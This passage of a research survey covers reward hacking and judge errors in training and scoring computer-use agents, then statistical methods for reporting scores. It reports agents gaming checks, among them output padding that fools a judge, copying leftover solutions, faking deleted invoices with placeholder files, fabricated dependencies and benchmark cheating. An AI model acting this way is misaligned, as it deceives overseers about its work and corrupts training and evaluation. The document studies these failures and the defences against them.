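The untrained models already made the same mistakes, which fits the earlier finding that false passes didn't become more common during training. When a group contained both correct programs and wrong ones that passed, GRPO gave them the same reward, so the reward didn't favour either kind. The wrong programs also had little in common. For the task that produced the most of them, all 55 programs with confirmed bugs were different, so there was no single trick to learn.

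The errors can still mislead training when every pass in a group is false, which happened in 12–14% of the groups with at least one pass. This share showed no measurable growth over runs of 800 steps in two model families, but in one family a rise of four percentage points could easily have gone undetected. The models were small and the tasks short, so a stronger agent on longer tasks may find more to exploit.

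### Evidence from computer use

During reinforcement learning in *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work in simulated apps, an agent learned to add increasingly complex text to its outputs, which caused the judge to pass them incorrectly. An extra check on output style stopped this.

*GSAR* (2026) compared rewards for phone agents. A model that judged single steps had a low false-negative rate but a high false-positive rate, and agents trained with it were less reliable in live tests than agents trained with GSAR's own rewards. This is evidence that lenient rewards harm training, but the weaker agents may have learned from noisier rewards without exploiting them.

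Agents that work through text commands take shortcuts too. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions left in their coding environments, and that the developers removed those solutions. *Tmax* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally deleted the invoices it was supposed to read, created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. The agent wrote in its reasoning that the checker probably looked only at the final state. The checker worked in this case and gave the attempt a score of 0.

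Checkers for desktop tasks can have much larger loopholes. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that a program scored 73% on OSWorld without solving a single task. The program was built to exploit benchmarks, so its score doesn't show how often agents would find these loopholes in ordinary training.

### Is it 11 hours or 270?

Reward hacking also makes it hard to measure what a finished model can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

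The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

| Cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. A cheating attempt doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. Discarding those attempts left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a capable model. METR's later update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes such capabilities as getting harder to measure.

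Published cheating rates also vary with the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports a rate of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the CheatBench benchmark, while Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 4.1% for the same model on a tracker from the security company Gray Swan.

### Checks the agent can't see

A hidden check stops an agent from reading the answers or fitting its work to known tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a set of long programming tasks, hides the expected outputs, generates new inputs at grading time for some tasks, and shuts down the agent's processes before computing the reward. Its developers also attacked their own verifiers to find weaknesses. A similar defence for the invoice agent would be to use new customers in every attempt.

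Hardening the graders takes work for each environment, but it can be very effective. Gupta and Joshi report that it cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% for one set of tool-using agents without changing task success.

An agent can still learn to exploit a hidden check's errors through trial and error if the check contributes to the reward. A second check that never affects the reward avoids this, and the trainer can use it to detect when the reward diverges from the true outcome, but it doesn't correct the divergence. If the trainer compares many runs and keeps the one that scores best on the second check, that choice also favours runs that the check wrongly scores highly.

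A check that is hard to exploit may also be too strict. In *How Complete Must an Environment Be to Train a Capable GUI Agent?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained phone agents with a verifier that rewarded only one reference route for each task. Their success rate was 41.1%, compared with 51.6% when the verifier accepted any route to the goal. In one group of eight attempts, seven deleted an alarm correctly, but six of them used a different menu from the reference. GRPO discouraged those six correct attempts, giving them an advantage of −0.35 and the seventh +2.47.

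### Audits and second opinions

Human auditors find more errors when they concentrate on suspiciously high scores. In the example with rare large errors, about 99% of attempts that score above 4 contain one, compared with 1% of attempts picked at random. With pass-or-fail rewards, every pass has the same score, so a trainer could instead audit tasks whose pass rate has suddenly risen. Auditing only high scores isn't enough to estimate α, which also requires a sample of the failures that scored lower.

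The amount of human checking required depends on how often training needs a correct verdict. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier at every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was mostly just delayed. Preventing collapse took a perfect verifier at every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct answers. In a run with two million attempts, auditing every tenth step by hand would take about 37,000 hours at 11 minutes per attempt, so people can realistically check only a small sample.

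Using several verifiers helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each pass 10% of failures independently, all three pass only 0.1%. But if each also independently rejects 10% of successes, requiring all three to pass a result rejects 27% of successes. In practice, judges aren't independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Training can exploit the errors that judges share. A checker that reads the mail server and a judge that reads the screenshots are more likely to make different mistakes than two similar judges.

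An easier way to look for hacking is to plant a shortcut and count how often agents use it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does this in 89 terminal tasks. The count is reliable for the planted shortcut but leaves out any others that agents find.

### Penalties, early stopping and retrained judges

A penalty for side effects lowers the reward when the agent changes something the task didn't require, such as an invoice's payment status. The designer has to separate these changes from ones the software makes on its own, such as new timestamps. A large penalty can also make doing nothing the best choice. If success earns a reward of 1, and the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts and causes a side effect in half of them, a penalty of 0.7 makes the expected reward 0.3 − 0.35 = −0.05, while an idle agent gets 0. The penalty also doesn't discourage an agent from changing nothing and claiming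 to have finished. There is little direct evidence on how such penalties affect the training of computer-use agents.

Early stopping can limit the damage when an independent measure of success is available. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical and science questions and compared the training reward with the verdicts of a panel of stronger judges. When a weak judge supplied the reward, it rose sharply while the panel's scores levelled off. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200, while the one trained with a stronger judge kept improving to 0.316. Stopping at step 200 would have kept the weak judge's best model, but that model would still have scored below the one trained with the stronger judge. The training reward alone would not have shown when to stop, because it was still rising.

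A trainer can also retrain the judge on the outputs that fooled it. In a study by Li and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, this cut the average number of false passes per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But a new search found inputs that still fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time. Each round of retraining also needs newly labelled failures and changes what the reward means, so scores from different stages of training are harder to compare.

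Even a judge that applies its rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run with a strong judge in which wrong verdicts didn't become more common, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of the prompts. More accurate scoring wouldn't fix that, because the fault was in the rubric.

The simplest defence is to tell the agent not to take shortcuts. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software and sometimes created fake replacements for missing components. An explicit instruction made this less common, but some agents broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small, and in training the instruction would have to counteract a reward that still reinforces the shortcut.

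## How should success be measured when runs vary and judges err?

Suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 30 tasks, running each task ten times, and a judge passes 150 of the 300 runs. The score is 50%, but it's uncertain for three reasons. A different set of 30 tasks might have been easier or harder, the agent might do better or worse if it ran the same tasks again, and the judge may have passed some failures and rejected some successes.

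### Why 300 runs aren't 300 tests

If the 300 runs were independent, the standard error of the score would be √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 300), or 2.9 percentage points. But runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose 12 tasks succeed in all ten runs, 12 in none and six in exactly five. A standard error that groups runs by task treats each task's success rate as one observation:

standard error = √[sum over tasks of (task's rate − overall rate)² ÷ (T × (T − 1))],

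where T is the number of tasks. Here 24 tasks lie 0.5 away from the overall rate, so the sum is 6 and the standard error is √(6 ÷ 870), or 8.3 points. The 300 runs are about as informative as 36 independent tests.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a general formula for the standard error that also works for groups of unequal size. On one reading benchmark, grouping the questions by passage tripled the standard error. Tasks that share a template or an application may need grouping too.

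More runs of the same tasks would barely help here. The standard error is about 9.1 points with one run per task, 8.3 with ten and 8.2 with infinitely many. Running 60 tasks once each would reduce it to 6.5, with a fifth of the runs needed for ten per task. Reruns help more when the outcome of each task is less predictable. In Miller's example, where success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a second run cuts the variance by a third, but no number of reruns can cut it by more than two-thirds.

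With so few tasks, the usual interval of two standard errors either way is also unsafe. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred data points. If an agent solved all 30 tasks, for example, this interval would have zero width, while a 95% Wilson interval, which assumes the tasks are independent, would extend down to 89%.

The best way to compare two agents is to run both on the same tasks and analyse the difference in their scores on each task. If the same tasks are hard for both agents, much of the uncertainty from task difficulty cancels out. For example, if each agent's average score has a standard error of 8.3 points and their scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 8.3 points, compared with 11.7 if the analysis ignores the pairing.

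### These tasks or new ones?

The choice of tasks matters if the company wants to know how the agent will do on next month's work, but not if it only wants to know how the agent does on this particular benchmark.

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent never solved 83 of them, always solved 10 and sometimes solved 35. A score based on four runs per task has a standard error of 1.01 points on those same tasks. For new tasks of the same kind, the published figures imply a standard error of about 3 points. Treating the runs as independent gives 1.75 points, which is too high for the same tasks and too low for new ones.

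Average scores on a fixed set of tasks can be quite stable between runs. In *ComponentBench* (2026), four models ran 278 computer-use tasks twice, and no overall pass rate moved by more than 1.4%. Yet when the agents could use browser tools, between 2.5% and 9% of individual tasks changed result, depending on the model. Other benchmarks are less stable. *PPT-Eval* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points across three runs of one agent on PowerPoint tasks. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense task in one run and 0.10 in another.

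Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely token, doesn't remove this variation. *WatchPoint* (2026) did this for web-programming tasks, and 11.5% of 980 tasks still had different results in two runs. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the agent being measured.

The judge can add variation to the scores. Vaghasiya and colleagues evaluated the same setup on LiveMCPBench 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%. Grading each stored trajectory twice would show how much of such a spread comes from the judge, but would not reveal mistakes the judge makes both times.

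### When training runs differ

Claims about a training method are also uncertain because training the same model again can produce a different agent. Sahu and Pandey (2026) measured this variation in *Teach it to stop, not just to click* for Holo3, a computer-use agent with 35 billion parameters. They identified mistakes it repeatedly made on imitation websites and trained it to take the right action instead. They then counted how often it took that action in situations from new attempts.

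After training, the agent stopped at the right point after placing an order 97% of the time, with little difference between training runs. Clicking the "Remote" filter on a job site was much harder to teach. Five training runs gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%.

Across ten runs, the results for the filter seemed to form two clusters, with about 40% of the runs scoring near 9% and the rest near 80%. A test for more than one cluster gave p = 0.07, so the split is plausible but not established. The split is between training runs, not between hard tasks or reruns of a finished agent, and rescoring a finished agent on the same stored screens gave practically identical results. A second agent, Fara-7B, learned the same click without such a collapse.

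Hard tasks may split into those an agent almost always completes and those it almost always fails, but this seems to depend on the agent and the tasks. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, nearly three-quarters of the tasks had the same result in all eight runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), which used a mid-range coding model to expose variation, half of the 32 scenarios had mixed results over five runs.

Sahu and Pandey also repeated the training with three sets of training data and eight random seeds. For the filter, the choice of data explained 48% of the variance and the seed no more than 10%. Repeating a run with a new seed but the same data would therefore miss much of the uncertainty. They calculate that, with this much variation, comparing one training run per method would get the sign of a 7.7-point improvement wrong 33–44% of the time. A benchmark average probably varies less than the success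 rate of one difficult click, but these results are still a good reason to distrust small gains from single training runs.

Their test of complete tasks was smaller. On an imitation of LinkedIn, the retrained agent succeeded in 8 of 20 attempts and the original in 0 of 15 (p = 0.006). They added attempts after the first results looked promising, which makes that p-value somewhat too low.

### Once, on average or every time

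An average of 50% can describe very different agents:

| Agent | Average success | At least one of three runs | All three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half of the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

Pass@k measures whether at least one of k runs succeeds, which is useful when someone can check several attempts and pick a good one. Pass^k measures whether all k runs succeed, which is more relevant to an invoice agent that sends reminders without supervision. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) reports both for web agents because nearly identical averages can hide many changes on individual tasks. According to *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), most computer-use benchmarks still report results from single runs.

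If c of n runs succeed, the estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, where pass^8 is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%, and interprets this too literally as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or 17%. The estimate is right on average over many sets of ten runs, but for one task it jumps from 2% to 20% to 100% as the number of successes goes from eight to nine to ten. Estimating pass^8 well therefore takes many tasks or many more than ten runs.

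Reports should also state when a score is the best of several runs. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the best-of-four score was higher than the average of four in all 76 combinations of model and agent software, by up to 19.4 points. The best of four can never be lower than the average, so comparing one agent's best-of-four score with another's average favors the first agent even if the two are equally good.

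An agent that succeeds repeatedly at one task may still fail at other tasks of the same type. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested ten versions of each type of office task. One agent succeeded in 78.7% of attempts but handled all ten versions for only 40.6% of the types. If each attempt had independently had a 78.7% chance of success, the agent would have handled all ten versions for about 9% of the types, so its failures were concentrated in certain types.

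### Correcting the score for the judge's mistakes

If a judge with α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 passes 50% of runs, the true success rate is

(observed pass rate − α) ÷ D = (0.50 − 0.10) ÷ 0.70 = 57%.

This is the reward correction applied to an average, and statisticians call it the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

With 1,000 independent runs and exactly known error rates, the standard error of the corrected score is 2.3 points. In practice, the company has to estimate the error rates too. Suppose a person audits another 100 runs that the judge has graded and finds 57 successes, 11 of which the judge failed, and 43 failures, four of which the judge passed. The estimated error rates are about 0.1 for failures and 0.2 for successes, but because they come from so few runs, the standard error of the corrected score rises to about 5.6 points. The 95% interval is roughly 46% to 68%.

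*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for such an interval. If the same tasks recur, simulation is easier, and the method that *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses for scientific papers would also work here. The company would resample whole tasks with replacement, draw the judge's error rates from their uncertainty distributions, apply the correction, and repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval.

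Reusing a judge's error rates measured on another agent is risky. Suppose two agents both succeed 57% of the time, but the judge's β is 0.2 for one and 0.3 for the other. Their observed pass rates are 50% and 44%. Correcting both with β = 0.2 gives 57% and 49%, which widens the gap from 6 points to 8 when the true gap is zero.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on biology questions. One judge had a D of 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. In one comparison, sharing error rates between models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler recommends measuring D separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval.

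### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a method, PPI, that corrects the judge's average error without estimating α and β. With the same 1,000 judged runs and 100 audits, the calculation is

judge's pass rate + average of (human verdict − judge's verdict) in the audits.

The judge passed 50 of the 100 audited runs and the person passed 57, so the estimate is 50% + 7% = 57%. This is the same idea as correcting a surrogate with random audits.

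A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human pass rate in the audits and adds

λ × (judge's pass rate in the 1,000 runs − judge's pass rate in the 100 audited runs).

The weight λ determines how much to rely on the judge. At 0 the method ignores the judge, and at 1 it is ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the best weight, which is 0.62 here, and the variance of each method. Their formulas give these standard errors for the example:

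| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| The 100 audits alone | 4.9 points |
| Fixed-rate correction | 5.6 points |
| PPI | 4.2 points |
| PPI++ | 3.7 points |

So the fixed-rate correction is less precise here than ignoring the judge. It uses the audits only to estimate α and β, and doesn't use the fact that 57 of 100 randomly chosen runs succeeded. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the same audits and large samples, PPI is always more precise than the fixed-rate correction.

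PPI also works when the judge's errors follow a pattern, as long as the audits are a random sample of the runs being scored, including both passes and fails.

The fixed-rate correction can be better when the company already has many labels from earlier evaluations. In this example, it is more precise than PPI++ with 100 new audits once it has about 300 old labels. This holds only if the judge still errs at the same rates, and the company needs some new audits to check that.

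### Full completion and partial credit

A score also depends on what counts as success. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 long tasks, averaging about 27 checkpoints each. A task counts as fully complete only if the agent passes every checkpoint, while the partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Most of the points come from code, and about 11.5% come from model judges.

The two scores can be far apart. If an agent had an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, its average partial score would be 95%, but it would fully complete only 25% of tasks. They can also rank agents differently. These results, in percent, are for a limit of 500 steps and agents that could perform several actions per step:

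| Agent | Full completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2 | 48.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0 | 49.5 |

GPT-5.5 has a slightly higher partial score than Opus 4.7 but completes fewer tasks. Such differences are uncertain with only 108 tasks. If each task is an independent test, the 95% interval for Opus 4.8's full completion rate is about 14% to 29%.

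Partial credit is useful for comparing agents that rarely finish anything. None of the models plotted in the paper completed any task that takes a person more than 163 minutes. But an agent can get a high partial score for work the user can't use, such as reminders it drafted but never sent.

Newer results are higher on both measures. Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* page, which collects published results, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first on July 10, 2026, with a partial score of 62.6%. A later version of the page lists a best full-completion rate of 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3, and partial scores above 75%. According to the page, its entries mix benchmark releases, step limits and graders, and some come from the companies selling the agents. The official leaderboard is also too out of date to determine the ranking. As of September 3, it had not changed since June 25, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard*.

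The step limit alone can change a comparison. At a limit of 150 steps, Yutori lists partial scores of 46.7% for GPT-5.5 and 20.3% for Opus 4.7 with one action per step. At 500 steps, the same configurations score 49.5% and 49.1%.

### What to report with a score

To make a score interpretable, its publisher should state:

- The agent's model version, reasoning setting, tools and step limit.
- The benchmark release. Epoch AI points out that one update to the original OSWorld affected most of its task instructions, and that later edits changed about 10% of them.
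- The number of tasks, the number of runs per task, and how the score counts crashed runs and cheating. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% with a standard deviation of 0.0, but from a single run, which can't show any variation.
- Whether the score is for average success, success in at least one run or success in every run, and whether it gives partial credit.
- An interval that groups runs by task, and whether it applies to these tasks or to new ones.
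- The grader, its error rates on this agent's runs, and how many runs people audited and how they chose them. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), for example, used Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, the model judge and the simulated user on OSWorld 2.0, while the original paper used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge and user.
- For a training method, the result of every training run, and whether the runs used different data or only different seeds.
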